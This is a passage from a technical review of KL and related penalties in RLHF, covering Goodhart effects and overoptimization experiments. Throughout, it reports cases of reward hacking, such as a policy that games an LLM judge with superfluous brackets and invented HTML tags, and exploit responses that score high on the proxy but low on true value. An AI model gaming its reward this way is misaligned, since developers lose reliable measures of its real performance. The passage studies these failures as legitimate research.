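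A plain logit fit also leaves out the reference. In the running example at β = 1, the policy gives B, the better response, only 23% of the time. An analyst who assumed equal starting weights would estimate λ at about −6, or at zero if negative values weren't allowed, when the true value is 1.

Rewording the game can also change how a model plays. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same game in more formal terms, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate on low numbers rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. They found that a constant bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as any QRE they tried. Their λ estimates also used a payoff formula that came from an earlier description of the game and didn't match the points the models played for. In the original study, Kimi K2 returned empty answers in 1,274 of 1,280 cases, and the program recorded each as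 a claim of 1, whatever the secret number was, so the model's λ described a software default.

### Penalized games in training

Researchers at Meta applied a KL penalty to the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate and then move simultaneously. Their method, piKL, searches for policies that earn a high payoff against the other players, with a penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate human moves. The penalty keeps the search close to human conventions, because self-play alone can settle on conventions that human players don't share.

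*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues published in 2024, brought the approach to language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response y to y′. Two policies then compete for the annotator's preference, and each pays its own KL penalty toward the reference. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the unique solution as the QRE of this game. At that solution, both policies satisfy

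π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β)

where P(y ≻ π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π itself.

A reward that depends on the competing responses can represent preferences that a fixed score for each response cannot. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 70% to 30%. No set of fixed scores can match all three preferences. If the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the equilibrium at β = 0.1 is about 0.58, 0.17 and 0.25. C becomes more likely because annotators usually prefer it to A, the most common response.

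The penalty also biases the solution. Without it, the equilibrium policy would give each response a third of the time, and no other policy could beat it in more than half of comparisons. Always answering C beats the penalized equilibrium in 58% of comparisons. The earlier ceiling limits this advantage over 50% to β · log(1/π_ref(C)), or 23 percentage points here, so a smaller β lowers the limit on the bias. But at β = 0.02, repeatedly replacing the policy with its best penalized reply makes it cycle rather than converge.

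The same β can also keep the policy closer to the reference in this game than with a reward model. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference gives B 20% of the time, and 55% of annotators prefer B. The responses' win probabilities differ by 0.05, but a reward model fitted to the same annotators' preferences would give them rewards that differ by 0.2. At β = 0.1, B's probability therefore rises to 29% in the preference game and 65% with the reward model.

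Smaller steps can avoid the cycling. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) studies self-play on recorded data in which each update moves the policies only part of the way. It proves that the final policies converge, so averaging over the whole run is unnecessary. The error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the amount of data, and the error due to limited training shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. These guarantees require data that cover what happens when one player departs from the equilibrium. They apply to the game with the penalty included, so the bias remains. The paper leaves the application to language models for future work.

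A person who uses several AI systems can also benefit from responding smoothly. Collina and colleagues consider a user who consults systems from competing providers. None of the providers shares the user's goals, but the paper assumes that some weighted combination of their goals comes close. For instance, a doctor might consult models that each favor a different company's drugs, so that the biases cancel out on average. If the user always takes the action that looks best, the paper's proof requires that a perfectly aligned system could have taught the user exactly which action to take. If the user responds smoothly, with a quantal response, the proof requires only that such a system could have conveyed roughly how good each action is. Then, in every equilibrium among the providers, the user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned system.

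## Whether staying close protects against a wrong reward

Giving up some proxy reward doesn't always raise the true reward, even when the proxy is wrong. Whether it does depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the true reward, and random noise in the scores isn't enough to produce a gain.

### Unbiased noise is not a reason to randomize

Suppose the scores of responses A and B, 1.0 and 1.2, are each the response's true value plus noise that averages zero, and that nothing else distinguishes the two. Before seeing the scores, a developer would expect a true gap of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the noise in the measured gap has the same standard deviation, and the true gap and the noise are both normally distributed, the best estimate of the true gap is half the measured one, so B's expected lead is 0.1. In general, the estimate is the measured gap times s²/(s² + n²), where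 s and n are the standard deviations of the true gap and the noise. This factor is always positive, so noise shrinks B's expected lead but never reverses it, and always answering B earns the highest expected true reward.

With a uniform reference, the best penalized policy at β = 0.1 answers B 88% of the time. There is a 24% chance that A is actually the better response. Always answering B beats an even mix by 0.05 of true reward on average, with a standard deviation of 0.071 across the possible true gaps. The 88% policy beats the even mix by 0.038, with a standard deviation of 0.054, so it gives up 0.012 of expected true reward for steadier results. The expected gain and the risk shrink in the same proportion, and most of the risk would average out over thousands of prompts with independent errors even without the penalty.

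A reference model usually does carry information, since its training made sensible text more likely than gibberish. Suppose a response the reference favors by 80 to 20 is better by 0.3 on average, again with a standard deviation of 0.2. Combining this with B's measured lead of 0.2 gives an estimate halfway between the two, with A ahead by 0.05. Maximizing the proxy now picks the wrong response. B would need a measured lead above 0.3 to be the better choice. A penalty of β = 0.216 sets the break-even point at that lead, because β · log 4 = 0.3.

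Even at this well-chosen β, the policy answers B 39% of the time, so it scores 0.019 lower than always answering A. Always picking the likelier response under π* would avoid that loss and keep the benefit of the reference. Sampling at T = 0 does this when the temperature acts on whole responses.

### Gaussian errors slow progress without reversing it

Let V be a response's true value and X the proxy's error, so that r = V + X. Suppose that across the reference's responses V and X are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. The best penalized policy reweights each response by exp(r/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so V and X stay independent. For V, the reweighting gives

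exp(−v²/2σ_V²) · exp(v/β) ∝ exp(−(v − σ_V²/β)²/2σ_V²)

which is the same bell curve with its mean moved to σ_V²/β. The mean of X moves to σ_X²/β in the same way. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared shift divided by twice the variance. Adding the two gives

E[V] = σ_V²/β and KL = (σ_V² + σ_X²)/(2β²)

and eliminating β gives

E[V] = σ_V² · √(2 · KL / (σ_V² + σ_X²))

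True reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence and never falls. At a given β, the error doesn't affect true reward, but it increases the divergence needed for the same gain. With σ_V = 1, a divergence of 8 nats raises true reward by 4 units if the proxy is perfect, by 2.83 if the error has the same standard deviation as the true value, and by 1.79 if the error's standard deviation is twice as large.

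The square root is also a general limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the gain in reward is at most of order √KL whenever the reward's tails under the reference are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Some of that gain is lost in going from the proxy to the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the measurements of Gao and colleagues as gold reward rising like √KL and then declining, and the Gaussian model accounts only for the rise.

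Letting V and X be correlated doesn't produce the decline either. If they are jointly normal, E[V] becomes (σ_V² + Cov(V, X))/β, which, as β falls, either rises steadily or drops from the start. A weakening correlation between the proxy and the goal isn't in itself a sign of harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) analyzes the same jointly normal case and finds that as selection on the proxy strengthens, its correlation with the goal goes to zero while the goal rises without limit. The paper calls this the benign form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

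### The point where true reward turns down

An exact condition for the turning point follows from the formula for π*. As 1/β increases, the log-probability of each response changes at the rate r(y) − E[r]. The average true value therefore changes at the rate

dE[V]/d(1/β) = Cov(V, r)

where the covariance is taken over the trained policy's own responses. Weakening the penalty helps as long as the proxy and the true value are positively correlated among the responses the policy now gives. A reward model's accuracy on the reference's responses settles only the direction of the first step.

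Adding a response C that exploits a flaw in the reward model shows the sign change. The reference model produces A 79.9% of the time, B 20%, and C 0.1%. The reward model gives C a score of 1.5, but C's true value is 0. The true values of A and B equal their scores.

| β | P(C) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 0.001 | 1.041 | 1.039 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 1.048 | 1.045 |
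| 0.14 | 0.021 | 1.111 | 1.079 |
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 1.152 | 1.061 |
| 0.05 | 0.653 | 1.391 | 0.412 |
| 0.02 | 0.9999 | 1.500 | 0.0001 |

At β = 0.14, the policy gives up 0.39 of the available proxy reward and gets close to the most true reward that any β allows. At β = 0.05, its true reward is far lower than the untrained reference's, even though the proxy misjudges only one in a thousand of the reference's responses. The proxy reward rises smoothly as β decreases, so it can't be used to tell when to stop lowering β.

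### When the error has heavy tails

In this example, the exploit's score was only slightly above B's. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors that can be enormous. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. They first prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy within that budget exceeds the target.

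The proof constructs such a policy by taking all responses that score above a threshold t and raising their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, since a fraction c/t of responses now scores more than t. The divergence is roughly (c/t) · log[(c/t)/p], where p is the original probability of a score above t.

Suppose the probability p of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Raising their share to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million and a share of one in 100,000, the gain is still at least 10, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, such as p = e^(−t), the same thresholds and shares give divergences of 9.9 and 10.0 nats, so using rarer and more extreme responses does not reduce the divergence.

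A policy this close to the reference can't have gained much true value if true value is light-tailed. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise its mean by at most 0.024. Kwa and colleagues call a huge proxy reward with no true gain *catastrophic Goodhart*. The penalty can't rule this out at any β when rewards are heavy-tailed, because the sum Z in the formula for π* is then infinite and the penalized objective has no maximum.

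The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that true value has no upper bound. This happens because, as in the Gaussian derivation, independence splits the weight exp(r/β) into one factor for V and one for X, so wherever Z is finite, V has the distribution it would have if the proxy were perfect.

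They find the same contrast when the policy samples from the reference and keeps only responses that score above a threshold. With independent, sufficiently heavy-tailed error, a very high score almost always comes from one extreme error, and the average true value of the kept responses returns to the reference's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome to the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the independence assumption and gives an example of the strong form in which optimizing the proxy drives the goal's expected value to zero, the worst possible result because the goal is never negative.

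### Measured tails, and what they leave open

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B, have heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

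Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. By these figures, a policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.019 in average reward. Catastrophic Goodhart needs responses with far larger scores or far higher probabilities. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out such responses.

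A light-tailed proxy reward suggests light-tailed errors, but the theorem that would then offer reassurance also requires the errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. They show that unbiased errors aren't enough. In their counterexample, true value V is standard normal, and the error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Nearly all extremely high scores then come from mediocre responses with large positive errors. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the responses above it tends to 1, because a response with V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold. The paper's footnote incorrectly gives the limit as 0, but the gain in true value stops either way.

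They explain Gao and colleagues' overoptimization by the same kind of dependence. Responses with large errors may have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, so selecting for error lowers quality. Another possible explanation they mention is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem for heavy tails also shows only that bad policies exist. Many policies earn a high penalized reward, and training might reach one whose divergence and true value both keep growing. They consider this more likely than a collapse toward zero divergence when β is fixed. They are more pessimistic about runs that adjust β to hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the proxy reward is large, they argue, a policy can raise it further at the same divergence by making its exploits more extreme and using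 less of that divergence to improve quality. Their argument is informal, and they offer no experiment to test it.

A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail test, rules out unlimited proxy reward at negligible divergence. It doesn't rule out overoptimization, which occurs in the three-response example even though no score exceeds 1.5. Bounding a reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose true profits are heavy-tailed. If developers clip its reward, the agent has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

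### Chi-squared penalties

The KL penalty is weak against exploits because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a response that becomes a thousand times likelier costs just 6.9β. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1

averages the ratio itself, so the same response contributes about 1,000. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

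Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this divergence. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ across the reference's behavior. They call it *reward hacking* when optimizing the proxy leaves the policy with less true reward than the reference. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive normally. But a policy optimized for speed stops cars on the on-ramps to keep the highway flowing freely, which makes the stopped cars' commutes arbitrarily long.

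If gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference, their theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

In the proof for single responses, ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Subtracting ρ times the standardized true reward from the standardized proxy leaves an error with variance 1 − ρ² under that policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the average error by at most its standard deviation times √χ², where χ² is the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. Any proxy gain beyond that bound must come from true reward.

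For the three-response example, ρ is 0.84. At β = 0.14, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.033, and the actual gain is 0.040. At β = 0.05, χ² is about 425, and the theorem no longer guarantees a gain. A developer needs an estimate of ρ to use the bound, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement over the reference.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) also arrives at the chi-squared divergence, by analyzing the statistical error of reward models. It assumes that developers fit the reward model to comparisons of the reference policy's responses. If the reward model's mean squared error on those responses is ε², its average error on another policy's responses is at most about ε · √(1 + χ²), where χ² is that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. A chi-squared penalty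 therefore penalizes a policy for uncertainty in the rewards predicted for its responses. The method also assumes that rewards are bounded and that the network can represent the best policy under the new penalty.

Their algorithm changes one line of DPO to combine both divergences. It can make a response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as it was before fine-tuning, while the KL penalty alone allows a factor of exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and 22,026.

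A simple example shows how the KL and chi-squared penalties differ. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It also gives two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons in the data. The data can easily contain neither rare response, so the reward model can confuse them. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless response 96% of the time, while the chi-squared version gives it about 2% of the time at most.

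A defender of KL can answer that β = 0.05 is too small here. At β = 0.145, the KL-penalized policy gives the safe response 94% of the time and earns 0.47, close to the 0.5 earned by always giving that response. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that every β can fail. Their experiments suggest a similar answer. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the results against a baseline.

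| β | Passes over the data | Chi-squared win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. The chi-squared penalty helps when β is too small or training goes on too long. However, the combined penalty is stricter at the same β, since it kept the policy much closer to the reference throughout.

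Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment had similar results. They used a large reward model as the true reward and picked the best coefficient for each penalty. The median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference and 9.16 for a policy trained without a penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the 0.13 gap between them is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Chi-squared also worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters to developers who can't find the best coefficient because they can't measure true reward.

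For agents, what the penalty compares may matter more than which divergence it uses. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a controller that gives insulin to diabetic patients, with a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference's actions but let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. True reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the reference and −73.4 with a KL penalty on actions. It improved to −48.9 when the KL penalty instead compared how often each policy reached each combination of state and action. A chi-squared penalty on the same frequencies raised it only slightly further, to −47.6.

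The stricter penalty limits improvement when the reward is right. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and a checker grades the answers reliably. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty lets the solution rate reach 96%, while the chi-squared penalty caps it at about 11 times the original rate, or about 1%. The chi-squared penalty blocks rare correct answers along with rare exploits because it measures only how unusual a response was under the reference.

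### Correcting the reward instead

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to limiting the policy at all. They argue that training with a KL penalty still maximizes the same faulty proxy reward within a smaller region, so the penalty is a "last-resort hedge" that limits damage without repairing the reward. They propose changing the reward to reflect its uncertainty.

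They assume that the absolute errors in the proxy's scores for one prompt, summed over all responses, are at most δ. For each reward function within that limit, a policy's *regret* is the gap between its reward and the best reward available under that function. The method picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. It therefore limits how far the policy might fall short of the best alternative, whereas under the adversarial reading, the KL penalty protects the lowest reward the policy might earn.

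The exact solution for A and B always gives B when δ is at most 0.2, the gap between their scores. It gives B 70% of the time at δ = 0.5 and 55% at δ = 2, and it approaches an even split as δ grows. This solution doesn't depend on the reference. With more responses, growing uncertainty pushes the policy toward a uniform distribution over all possible texts, most of them gibberish, whereas a KL penalty would push it back toward the reference.

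The practical algorithm avoids this by starting from a trained model and adding a bonus to sampled responses that have high scores but relatively low probability. Wang, Liu and Blanchet tested it on a policy with half a billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the gold standard. The algorithm's gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for the best standard algorithm and 0.79 for a method that guards against the lowest possible reward. Its advantage was clearest when the proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs, and the methods performed about equally at 95.2% agreement.

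These results don't show that the correction beats a KL penalty, because every run used a KL coefficient of zero. The developers also used the gold model to calibrate δ and tune the other settings. Anyone with such a model could use it to choose β, or to stop training when the gold reward peaks. The paper's proof that guarding against regret beats guarding against low reward assumes that the proxy ranks all responses correctly, and in that case always giving the top-scoring response would do at least as well as either.

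The algorithm also depends on KL divergence in another way. It increases δ as the policy moves away from the reference, and it justifies this with an inequality that a defender of the penalty could adopt. If h(y) is the absolute error in the score of response y, then for any β above zero

E_π[h] ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · log E_ref[exp(h/β)]

This is the inequality behind the earlier adversarial guarantee, with h in place of the adversary's cut. Subtracting the right-hand side from the proxy reward gives a lower bound on the true reward, and π* maximizes that bound. The KL penalty therefore corrects for reward error without assuming that error and value are independent. The last term is finite only if the errors have light enough tails, so the guarantee fails in the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues describe.

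The bound can also be too loose to guarantee any improvement over the reference. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, it guarantees a true reward of 1.038, just below the reference's 1.039, although the policy's true reward is 1.052. At β = 0.14, near the best setting, it guarantees only 0.54.

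## What happened when RLHF experiments varied the penalty

These bounds are too loose to show how much a penalty helps in practice, but experiments can measure this if something stands in for the true reward. The results are easiest to compare on a graph of true reward against KL divergence from the reference. A penalty might only stop the policy at a smaller divergence along the same curve, which developers can also do without a penalty by ending the run early. Or it might raise the curve, so that the policy earns more true reward at the same divergence.

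### The first sweeps

Stiennon and colleagues plotted an early version of this curve. They trained summarizers to different distances from the supervised model and found the rise and fall in labelers' approval described earlier.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that a chat assistant's reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so quadrupling the divergence roughly doubles the gain. Gao and colleagues saw similar growth in their proxy scores, except for a bend at small divergences. The Gaussian model in the previous section also predicts a square root. But this relation is for the proxy reward, and the true reward may behave differently.

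### The curve of gold reward

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model as a stand-in for true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 already trained on human demonstrations. They trained it further with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty (β = 0), and shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

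With d = √KL, the gold reward followed

R = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the penalty.) The slope of the curve is a − b − b · log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward equals b · d. If x is the divergence as a multiple of its value at the peak, the gold reward as a share of its peak is √x · (1 − ½ log x), whatever the constants are.

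| KL relative to the peak | Share of the peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

The curve is flat near the top, so missing the best divergence by a factor of two loses little of the gain, but missing the best β by the same factor loses more. If proxy scores are normally distributed under the reference, the divergence of π* is proportional to 1/β², so halving β quadruples it. A β half the ideal size then loses 39% of the gain, while one twice the ideal size loses 15%, so it is safer to err toward a strong penalty. The formula can't hold at very small divergences, though, because its slope approaches infinity as the divergence approaches zero.

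A similar formula, R = d · (a − b · d), fitted *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy model, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado stirring up debris, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 the selected response was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so the decline in gold score is clear only in averages over many prompts.

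Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too large or needlessly small for another.

Larger reward models raised the whole curve, mainly by lowering b. If a/b is 2, lowering b by a fifth moves the peak to 2.7 times the divergence and makes it 32% higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same divergence.

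### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β while keeping the policy and the proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. With a stronger penalty, the run settled earlier and at a smaller divergence, with the same gold reward as an unpenalized run at that divergence. They describe the effect as similar to early stopping.

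At a given divergence, penalized policies scored higher on the proxy reward but not measurably higher on the gold reward. Because this widened the gap between the two scores, Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments. The theory explains the higher proxy reward. No policy at the same divergence beats π* on the proxy, so a run that approaches π* avoids changes that increase divergence without raising the proxy reward. If the proxy's errors were independent Gaussian noise, part of the extra proxy reward would have been real improvement, and the gold score would have risen too. It did not measurably rise, so the extra reward probably came from flaws in the proxy.

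They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on each update also restrained their unpenalized runs, and they don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Because the gold model and the proxies were networks of the same family, their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

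Even if the penalty only determines where a run ends up on the curve of true reward against KL divergence, it is useful in practice because the run settles there on its own. Without a penalty, someone has to stop the run near the peak, before true reward declines. However, choosing β well requires the same knowledge of true reward as choosing when to stop.

### Resetting the reference

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer models. The researchers trained four policies to summarize Reddit posts, with an open 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They tried six values of β from 0.03 to 0.08 for the smaller Pythia model and four from 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger one. They compared the ordinary penalty with *reference resets*, which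 replace the reference with the current policy every 200 steps. With resets, β was between 0.2 and 0.4 for the Pythia models. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

| Policy | Supervised model | DPO | DPO with resets | Reinforcement learning, fixed reference | Reinforcement learning, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
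| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference policy helped in a way that its effect on the optimum does not explain. Each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so after k rounds the optimum is the one that a fixed reference would give at β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore match a single run at β = 0.06. For Pythia 1B, the two reached similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. No fixed β that Ackermann and colleagues tried gave as good a tradeoff between gold reward and KL as resets did. Lowering β in steps to imitate the resets helped, but not as much.

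So gold reward depends on the path a policy takes during training as well as on its divergence. This limits Gao and colleagues' finding without contradicting it, because they varied the strength of the penalty and kept the reference fixed. Resets need many more training steps, and they gave no benefit for the largest Qwen model.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatter peaks in the reward. Right after each reset, the policy gradient grew and the proxy reward rose quickly. Later in the round, the gradient shrank, small random changes to the network's parameters reduced the reward less, and the proxy agreed better with the gold model on the policy's responses.

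### Penalizing the gradient instead

That observation led them to *gradient regularization*, a method with no KL term that subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective. The idea is that small changes to a response tend to break an exploit. If a judge model rewards a wrong answer only when it contains certain brackets, a slightly different response loses the reward, while a good answer stays good under small changes. If true reward changes gradually between similar responses, a sharp peak in the proxy must be an error. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which is not how language models choose tokens. They acknowledge that the method could also favor a flat peak where the proxy is wrong.

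They tested it on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the comparisons for the reward model and judged the final responses, so its preferences served as the true reward. They tried five values of β from 0.03 to 0.15 for the two smaller models, and 0.05 and 0.1 for the largest. The table gives win rates against the dataset's responses.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
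|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

These runs all used early stopping based on the win rate during training, but the runs without a KL penalty still fell 4 to 9 points short of those with one, and the smallest model did not improve at all without it. In these runs, the penalty therefore provided a benefit that early stopping did not.

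The algorithm may explain the difference from Gao and colleagues' result. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, so PPO-style clipping never took effect. Without the clipping that slowed Gao and colleagues' runs, their unpenalized runs may have passed the peak too quickly for early stopping to catch it. The comparison also favored the penalized runs, because it used the best of several β values but only one unpenalized setting.

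For the 1.5B model, the comparison with gradient regularization was repeated over three runs of the whole pipeline, including the supervised model and the reward model. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. The differences between runs were larger, with the KL penalty's win rate ranging from 25.1% to 38.5%. Resets did best of all with the most accurate reward model and worst with the least accurate one.

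### When a language model is the judge

Ackermann and colleagues also trained two models on grade-school math problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The judge received the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. Accuracy on test problems served as the true reward.

| Method | 0.5B accuracy | 1.5B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
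| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the judge's scores for the smaller model climbed while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to exploit the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model worked with the KL penalty but was ruined without it. The penalty improved the smaller model by 3.5 points, less than the standard deviation of 3.8 across the three unpenalized runs.

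Gradient regularization's lead is harder to interpret here than on AlpacaFarm, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune β for these runs. They didn't tune the strength of gradient regularization either, but they tried two learning rates with it and kept the better one. The KL penalty helped only where the reward was easy to exploit. When a rule-based check replaced the judge, the same β = 0.05 lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

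### An entropy bonus in place of a reference

Any KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, so a good result could come from that limit alone rather than from the choice of reference. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) removed the reference and rewarded the policy for high entropy, which amounts to a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution over text. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

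With the usual reference and β = 0.05, training was stable at all three sizes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, the 1B and 6.9B models overoptimized at that rate. Both trained stably at a tenth of the rate, but the bonus wasn't responsible, since the 1B model did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8B model overoptimized at every bonus tested, from 0.01 to 0.5, even at a twentieth of the original rate, and never beat the supervised model.

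Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failure to the direction in which each term pushes the policy. When a policy drifts, its responses become less likely under the reference model, so the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. An entropy bonus grows as the policy's responses become less likely under the policy itself, so it rewards drift toward scattered, improbable text. In their runs, the change from one policy to the next stayed bounded with the KL penalty and kept growing with the entropy bonus. Tightening PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 didn't stop the growth in the 2.8B model.

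Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that it rewarded low entropy, kept the 1B model stable at the higher learning rate, with win rates close to those of the KL penalty at the best setting. But it produced no stable improvement in the 2.8B model.

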